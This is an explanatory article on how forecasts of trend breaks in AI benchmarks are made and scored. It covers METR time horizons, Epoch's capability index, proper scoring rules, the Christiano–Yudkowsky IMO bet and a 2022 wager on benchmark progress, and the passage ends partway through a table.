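# Predicting Trend Breaks in AI Benchmarks: How Forecasts Are Made, Scored, Credited and Bet On

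## Trend breaks, advance predictions and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. The best scores, plotted against the models' release dates, often follow a smooth curve for years, and forecasters extend the curve to estimate how later models will score. A trend break is a lasting departure from that curve. Progress may change speed, or it may jump to a new level and continue at the old speed. People who plan around AI care about the difference because small changes in a growth rate compound quickly. But a noisy series nearly always has some stretch that looks like a break in hindsight, so a claim to have foreseen one is worth little unless the forecaster recorded the prediction beforehand in a form others can check.

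Most of these forecasts concern either METR's time horizon measure or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. METR is a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest were single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The longest were programming and machine-learning projects that take eight hours or more.

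Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for a task. It estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable successful human attempt. AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands) tried each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure.

A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to that fall:

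$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit gives $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ close to 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are roughly $h/t$. The odds are then 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a task a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and 1 to 2 (33%) on one twice as long as the horizon.

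According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task times are based on how long a competent newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

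The paper regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date, using 13 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. This seven-month doubling became the default that forecasters of a break argued against, but it no longer describes the current pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's latest round of measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in that round as about 3.6 months.

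Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend line more than any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too low by a similar factor, which on a logarithmic scale lowers the whole line without changing its slope. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In contrast, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's stronger professionals may also have tended to get the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this remained untested.

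Errors that grow or shrink along the scale make trend breaks harder to detect than constant errors do, because they bend the trend line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the plot. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But progress would seem to speed up as models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if their underlying ability grew steadily. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both had horizons in or near that range shortly before the trend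 first seemed to speed up in 2024.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Epoch AI's ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one general score, without using the time humans take to complete tasks. It uses models that have taken several of the benchmarks to work out how hard each one is relative to the others, and models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Combining benchmarks is meant to keep the score useful after individual ones saturate, meaning their tasks have become too easy to tell the best models apart. As one benchmark saturates, harder ones that overlap with it extend the scale upwards.

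The statistics come from item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a typical version for a companion index of mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all of these together from the right and wrong answers. METR's formula has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the time a human takes in place of $b$.

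Abilities fitted this way have no natural zero or unit, so someone has to fix two points on the scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. An ECI value is abstract on its own, but Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian write that the index can include many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside quantity, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

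Saying that progress on the ECI has sped up assumes that a point gained at 150 represents as much improvement as a point gained at 130. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a step, and going from 115 to 130 need not add as much intelligence as going from 85 to 100. It also suggests that the same measurement artefact may explain why both the ECI and the time horizon accelerated in 2024. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks. These problems mostly affect claims that AI itself sped up, rather than forecasts of the ECI score, which only have to match the number Epoch AI publishes.

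### Slope changes and level jumps

Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling takes up the same height. A slope change puts a kink in that line, and the distance from the old trend widens month after month. A level jump lifts the line once, after which it runs parallel to the old one. (Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, gives a curve that keeps steepening.)

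Suppose the old trend, doubling every seven months, puts the best model at one hour, and a new model comes in at two. Someone who believes in a level jump takes this for a single gain, with the old pace to follow. Someone who believes in a slope change thinks the doubling time fell to four months a little over nine months ago, which is how long a four-month doubling needs to gain one full doubling on a seven-month one. Their expectations for the next year are:

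| Months after the new model | Old trend | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 16 hours |

On the plot, the level-jump line stays one doubling above the old trend, while the slope-change line rises from one doubling above it to 2.3 doublings. Both lines start at the same point, so a forecaster cannot distinguish the two explanations using the surprising model alone. That requires results from later models, or from any earlier models that should have scored higher if the supposed nine months of faster growth had happened.

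Noise is another possible explanation, and by 2026 it was large. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the March 2025 pace. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

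Saturation also makes the newest points sensitive to analysis choices. METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Such a correction makes the trend line less steep, so part of a slope change that a forecaster had inferred from the latest few points could disappear without any new model coming out.

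More data makes a trend break easier to identify, but only up to a point. In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, but judged the apparent speed-up hard to distinguish from noise. A year later, Epoch AI had enough models to compare eight candidate curves. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions against later models, and repeated the test with later cutoff dates. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.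 On the fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### What makes a prediction an advance one

An advance prediction is a dated public statement of what new data will show, made before anyone involved has seen the data. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often publishes later than that, so people can use a model for a while before its horizon is published. A forecast made during that time still precedes the measurement, but it deserves less credit than one made before the model's release because its author may have spent days using the model.

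The forecaster also has to name a quantity. "Progress will speed up" is compatible with nearly any result, so a forecast should be much more specific, such as "the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports for a model released by 31 December". It has to state the 50% level because 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long, and it has to tie the deadline to the model's release because a model that comes out in December may have no figure until February.

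A forecast also needs a probability, because readers can't tell from a best guess alone how likely the forecaster thought a miss by a factor of two was. For a number such as a time horizon, a median with a low and a high percentile is usually enough to reconstruct a full distribution.

Credit also depends on a rival forecast, because someone who correctly predicts what everybody expects may teach nobody anything. In disputes over trend breaks, the rival is often the old trend extended to the same date, but that is a weak comparison if informed people had already stopped expecting the trend to continue. A different forecast stated by a named person is a better comparison.

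Last, a resolution rule, the written procedure for deciding whether the prediction came true, has to cover changed or missing measurements. METR (2026) moved to a new task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old intervals, but a bet on a narrow threshold could still have resolved differently. METR also does not measure every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A workable rule specifies which version of the suite counts, whether later corrections apply, and whether a missing figure cancels the prediction or leaves the decision to a judge.

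### Scoring rules and bits of credit

Once the answer is in, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a grade. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2, someone who said 80% scores −0.32 if the event occurs and −2.32 if it does not, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise:

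$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better here. The same 80% earns 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

Both rules are proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If a forecaster's credence (the probability they assign to a claim) is $q$ but they report $p$, their expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum is at $p=q$. A similar calculation gives the same result for the log score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between $p$ and the outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, so they would do better to exaggerate.

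The two rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens scores −6.6, and one who gives it zero scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Nguyen and Fithian use several proper rules to judge rival estimates of METR's success curves, which is sensible because the choice of rule might determine which one scores best.

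Bits of credit compare two people directly. If forecaster A gave probability $p_A$ to what happened and forecaster B gave it $p_B$, A's credit over B is

$$\log_2 \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

which is simply the difference between their log scores in base 2. If A said 60% and B said 15%, the ratio is 4 and A earns 2 bits. If both said 60%, nobody earns any. The ratio also tells an onlooker how far to move: someone who thought A and B equally likely to have the right picture should now favour A by 4 to 1.

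Bits from successive questions can be added together if each later probability takes the earlier answers into account. This condition is hard to meet for time horizons, because two models that METR tests on the same tasks share much of their measurement error. Two high readings in a row therefore provide less than twice the evidence of one, and a forecaster who adds up the bits without adjusting for the shared error will overstate the evidence.

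### Odds and implied probability

A bet contains a probability of its own. Someone who risks a stake $a$ to win $b$ expects to gain $pb - (1-p)a$, which is zero when

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A bet's implied probability is the credence at which it breaks even. Risking 30 dollars to win 10 implies 75%. Taking odds of 3 to 1 against, which means risking 10 dollars to win 30, implies 25%.

An accepted bet gives a bound on each side's credence. The person who takes 3 to 1 against an event apparently believes that its chance is at least 25%, and the person on the other side that it is at most 25%. The bet doesn't show how far either credence is from 25%. The odds people offer can also misstate what they believe, for instance when they hold out for a margin of profit.

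### A worked example

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 1 hour, and two forecasters predict the best horizon a year from now. The first expects the horizon to double every 7 months, which gives a median of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3 hours. The second expects it to double every 4 months, which gives a median of $2^3 = 8$ hours. Both describe their uncertainty as a normal distribution over the natural logarithm of the horizon, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about 1.65 either way. The first forecaster therefore gives a 68% chance to a result between 2.0 and 5.4 hours, and the second gives the same chance to a result between 4.9 and 13.2 hours.

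For a continuous quantity the height of each curve at the observed value takes the place of the probability. With equal spreads $s$, and with $x$, $m_{\text{slow}}$ and $m_{\text{fast}}$ as the logarithms of the result and the two medians, the ratio of the heights is

$$\frac{f_{\text{fast}}(x)}{f_{\text{slow}}(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{(x-m_{\text{slow}})^2-(x-m_{\text{fast}})^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

If the result is 8 hours, it equals the faster forecaster's median and is 0.89 log units above the slower one's. The likelihood ratio is $\exp(0.89^2/0.5)$, or about 4.9 to 1 in favour of the faster forecaster (2.3 bits). Someone who gave the faster forecast a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 83%, while someone who started at 20% should rise only to 55%. A result of 5 hours is almost halfway between the medians on a log scale, so the ratio is 1.1 to 1 in favour of the slower forecaster, which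 barely distinguishes the two forecasts.

The two could also bet on whether the result will exceed 5.1 hours, the midpoint. The faster forecaster gives that 81% and the slower one 19%, so each expects to profit at even stakes, or at any odds that imply a probability between 19% and 81%. If the result exceeds 5.1 hours, the faster forecaster's Brier score is 0.03 and the slower one's is 0.66, and the faster forecaster gains 2.1 bits over the slower. The bet pays the same for a result of 5.2 hours as for one of 8, even though the two forecasts nearly tie at 5.2 hours when their full curves are scored.

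Extreme results need more caution. For a result of 20 hours, the formula favours the faster forecaster by about 128 to 1, or 7 bits, even though 20 hours is 2.5 times that forecaster's median. Nearly all of that credit comes from the far tail of the slower forecaster's bell curve, which few people think about when they state a median and a spread.

The standard deviation of 0.5 has to cover measurement error as well as uncertainty about progress, so it is probably too small for recent models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.64 log units from measurement alone. Combining that with 0.5 for uncertainty about progress gives a total of about 0.81. The same 8-hour result then favours the forecaster who predicted faster progress by only 1.8 to 1, which is less than one bit of evidence.

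## The bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps. In 2021 they looked for a near-term question on which their forecasts would differ, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did so in July 2025.

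### The disagreement behind the bet

Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and profit from it. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky replied in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought that a technology with nearly all the right ideas can have almost none of the effect of one with all of them. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more and grows if it produces 1.001. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ended the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

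Yudkowsky often said that events such as the success of the Go program AlphaGo had surprised people with Christiano's views. Christiano thought the same events fitted his own view at least as well as Yudkowsky's. He wanted forecasts on record to correct for hindsight, including his own, and offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology.

### Why a question was hard to find

One candidate for a bet was income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to a starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two. He might have bet on "anything else" against a specific growth path, but Christiano was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when products failed to make money. Only big jumps in value would surprise Christiano, and the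 two couldn't agree on how to measure jumpiness. Yudkowsky also worried that competition would hold earnings well below the value of the technology.

Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia's shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so this would have been a bet against the stock market. They did disagree about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, but he could only win a bet on it when the world ended.

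Yudkowsky explained this by saying that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, so their predictions would agree until shortly before the end. Christiano answered that, if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't later claim those years as evidence for his view.

Yudkowsky also spread his probability over many possible surprises, while Christiano thought most of them unlikely. Two such people disagree mainly about rare events, and a single rare event usually doesn't happen, which settles little. Christiano therefore suggested collecting several. If he gave 5% to each of five independent surprises, Yudkowsky gave 20% to each, and none occurred, Christiano would outscore Yudkowsky by about 1.2 bits.

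The Olympiad question came up in the comments on the transcript. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if computers suddenly got much better at proving theorems and one won gold in 2024. Christiano put that at about 1%, soon raised it to 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus forecast an 8% chance for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the Metaculus figure to get his own estimate of 16%.

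Christiano then looked through ten past exams. He judged gold unlikely for a very impressive theorem prover on four of them, tough but possible on another four, and within reach on the remaining two. He had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold, and he raised his forecast to 8%. This at least doubled his forecast within days, without any news about AI.

### The terms and the stake

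The IMO is an annual contest for high-school students. They attempt three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Every problem is worth seven points, and the score needed for gold changes from year to year.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the exam earned gold under contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those exams, chosen by a set rule (usually number 6). Yudkowsky never gave his own probability for this.

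Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning public recognition. Christiano invited him to name a probability above 16%, which would have earned him more credit if an AI won gold and lost him more if none did. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also named no judge and relied on each other's honesty, even though their wording differed. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's terms required a system built before the exam. On the prediction market site Manifold, where a market on the bet would pay out once either man acknowledged success, traders argued over whether a new model's success on the 2024 exam would count. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet between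 other people on nearly the same event, with an adjudicator chosen in case they disagreed.

Shortly before the 2025 exam, Christiano posted detailed criteria on Manifold. The system had to exist before 15 July, finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and submit a single proof per problem, with no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He said he would have given about 10% to a looser version that allowed attempts on the 2025 exam until the end of the year. With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, a yes would have earned Yudkowsky only 0.68 bits, so an ambiguity about a few months of eligibility could have reduced his credit by almost a third.

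### What happened in July 2025

Google had come close in 2024, when its system scored 28 points out of 42, earning a silver medal. But the system took up to three days on some problems, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, so it would also have missed the time limit. The Manifold market reached about 85%, then fell to around 40% before the 2025 results.

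In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Google's model also worked within the time limit. Its result was better documented, because the IMO's own graders marked the proofs and the IMO's president confirmed the score.

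The mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that extra computing time, hints or a choice among many attempts can turn a bronze-level contestant into a gold-level one. He said he would not comment on results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand. Christiano's criteria addressed several of these problems, though outsiders had to rely on the companies' own statements for some of them. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved to yes on 9 December.

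Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, so Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the outcome of the bet was not entirely clear cut. But Christiano had given a separate probability for a gold medal, and he lost on that prediction.

### Scoring the bet

The credit for each possible outcome depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

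| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The forecasts differ by eight percentage points in both rows, which doubles a probability of 8% but raises one of 84% by only about a tenth. Both men expected that no AI would win gold, so an onlooker would have learned little about which of them to trust if none had.

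A commenter on Christiano's post restated this as a bet in which each man starts with 1,000 points and Christiano risks 333 of his against 37 of Yudkowsky's. Those odds imply a 10% chance of gold, which is between their two credences. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice as many points as Christiano. If none does, Christiano ends up with 8% more points than Yudkowsky.

This asymmetry is fair to Christiano because he expected to collect the small reward much more often. If the true chance of gold was 8%, his expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If it was 16%, Yudkowsky's expected gain was about 0.05 bits. So before the result, neither man could expect the bet to provide much evidence in his favour. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

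A portfolio of bets might also have changed the verdict. If they had made eight independent bets at 8% against 16%, and only the Olympiad event had happened, Yudkowsky would have gained 1 bit on it and lost 0.13 on each of the other seven, for a net gain of 0.08 bits. A forecaster who gives 16% to many surprising events that a rival puts at 8% will outscore the rival on every one that occurs, so readers can judge the forecaster only if they also see the ones that didn't occur.

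### How little one bit settles

On the face of it, someone who trusted the two men equally before the result should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who favoured Christiano by 9 to 1 should still favour him by 4.5 to 1, a drop from 90% to 82%.

Even that is probably too much. Christiano's post originally advised doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky after a gold, but a commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable because neither man had studied the question much. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, whereas readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

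The forecasts were only loosely connected to the models. Christiano described his 8% as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no long trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a jump there was compatible with smooth progress in areas where companies spend heavily. If an onlooker thinks typical believers in smooth progress would have given gold a 12% chance and typical believers in jumps 14%, the onlooker should treat the medal as only about 0.2 bits of evidence for jumps over smooth progress, regardless of the two men's own forecasts.

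The result also fits both views. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were unusually easy. All were rated 25 or lower on a difficulty scale used by the US team's coach, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The unsolved problem 6 was rated 50, or "brutal". Google had already reported in May that one of its models had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and Epoch AI concluded that the medals mainly showed better reliability. On this account, AI's mathematical ability rose fairly steadily, and one gain looked sudden because it crossed the threshold for a gold medal.

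Yudkowsky anticipated this sort of explanation in 2021, when he argued that people can usually find smooth curves underneath a surprising event afterwards, but can't use them to predict when the abilities they care about will appear. Christiano's low forecast for gold fairly illustrates that difficulty. It counts against his sense of how soon AI would do well at the Olympiad much more than against his belief that progress is smooth.

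### Later readings of the bet

In a Manifold comment before the exam, Christiano explained why his forecast had been low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a domain he knew (he had competed at the IMO), and that a wish to stay consistent with his early statements had kept his final number down. He also mentioned adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and a forecast chosen that way is more likely than average to be a mistake. But Christiano thought these biases were not the main explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

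His main worry had been that a traditional automated theorem prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, general language models won gold in a year when it required 35. He was right to doubt that they could solve hard combinatorics problems, at least in the case of problem 6.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that his forecast was closer, and that he had said all along that the future is hard to predict. Christiano himself had written in advance that a gold would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

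But Yudkowsky had also thought the event unlikely. He gave it a 16% chance, and his Brier score of 0.71 is poor, though better than Christiano's 0.85. One commenter on the 2022 post guessed 30%, citing only intuition. That guess scores 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's forecast, which is nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. The bet supports the claim that Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but not the claim that he predicted the gold medal.

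Christiano had also written down how a gold would change his views about AI. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a very rapid rise to overwhelmingly powerful AI) from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, so he planned to treat the medal as a little over one bit of evidence on each question. He added that he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and still couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

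## The 2022 wager that benchmark progress would be slow

In April 2022, two months after Christiano posted the terms of his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a wager in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) They bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026. The Olympiad bet concerned a single event in a field with no long trend to extend, but several of these seven had trends that anyone could have extrapolated. Both conceded in 2023. Barnett concluded that they had in effect bet on a slowdown, because the trends at the time already implied that they would lose.

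### The offer

Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a LessWrong post whose author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. They thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They offered even odds for the 2026 deadline and 3 to 1 odds for a version running to 1 January 2030, risking one dollar to win three in the latter.

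| Event | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Average above 80% by March 2023, but virology still about 60% in mid-2024 |
| Largest training run | Over 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, for one model | No ruling |
| MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students | Above 90% without a calculator or code | Passed by 12 September 2024 |
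| APPS, a programming benchmark | Above 80% on competition-level problems, with one attempt each and every test passed | No ruling |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal on Christiano's criteria | Passed in July 2025 |
| Household robot | Washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet, with under 1% errors and in under 120% of the human time | No ruling |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No ruling |

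"No ruling" means that the parties settled without having to decide the point.

Two people accepted the wager. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Tomás B. would break even on average if the chance of two or more events by 2026 was 50%, and Helm-Burger would if the chance by 2030 was 75%.

Several readers objected that these odds didn't contradict the post. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably give two of these events less than a 75% chance, and so decline the 2030 bet. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should give them much more than a 30% chance. Other readers inferred from the offer that the people making it also had short timelines, since they needed only a 25% chance of slow progress to break even on the 2030 version.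 Barnett did expect to lose that version, but he saw a large gap between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy.

### How the bet ended

In mid-2022 Google's language model Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous record had been 6.9%. Barnett then publicly lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each. By November he thought he would probably lose.

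He conceded on 16 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid his share to both takers. He didn't think he had lost under the bet's terms yet, but he expected that any win would rest on a technicality. Besiroglu paid on 23 December 2023. One of the takers accepted the early payment but kept the option of returning it if the outcome changed.

The original terms would have led to the same result. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its reasoning model o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. An opponent could have disputed this, because *HARP* (2024), a paper introducing a harder mathematics benchmark, notes that the o1 models' scores come from a subset of 500 problems. But the standard error on 500 problems is about one percentage point, so if the subset is representative, a score below 90% on the full set is very unlikely. The Olympiad golds of July 2025 were the second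 event, and two events were enough to lose either version of the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore have lost the 2026 bet about five months before its deadline and the 2030 bet more than four years before.

In February 2025, after models had already passed the MATH threshold, the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put their chance of winning the 2026 version at 8%.

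### Thresholds and the abilities they stood for

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, including those of its creators, who called it difficult. After Minerva's result, he downloaded the problems and found that many were routine. He later estimated that about 80% of them only required plugging numbers into a standard method. The 6.9% record had also come from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small, old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He mainly concluded that the dataset was easy, and he moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

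One commenter disagreed with that reading, and argued that if existing models had been able to solve these problems all along, forecasters had underestimated the models, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner. The commenter offered to replace MATH with a harder event and bet again at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying that he knew of no better dataset and that his mistake had been carelessness.

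APPS had a different weakness. DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode showed that incorrect programs could pass all the benchmark's tests, so a model could have reached 80% without solving 80% of the problems.

The MMLU condition erred the other way and was close to impossible to meet, which left six real events on the list. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions from each subject. In virology, 57% of the questions contained an error, and for 33% the official answer was wrong. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore score at most about 67% in virology, well below the 80% that Barnett and Besiroglu required in every subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full virology sample but 91% on its sound questions. A model could reach 80% only by reproducing many of the wrong answers, most plausibly because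 it had memorised them, and the terms excluded results from models trained on the test. Barnett's retrospective on the bet reviewed each milestone but missed this problem and judged the MMLU condition easy.

Some readers thought AI could become dangerous through software alone while still being bad at driving and dishwashing, so slow progress on the robot and car events would not have reassured them. Barnett had favoured benchmarks because he thought people on both sides expected high scores before AGI.

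### How correlation changes the fair odds

Barnett and Besiroglu won if at most one event occurred. If each of the seven has probability $p$ and they are independent, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{at most one}) = (1-p)^7 + 7p(1-p)^6$$

With $p$ at 20%, this comes to 58%. But the events were not independent, because faster AI progress would make nearly all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance that progress is fast, and each event has a 50% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each event still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at most one happening rises to 65%.

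The effect is much larger when the events are more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally probable, and each event has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

| Overall chance of each event | Independent | Two speeds of progress | All seven or none |
|---|---|---|---|
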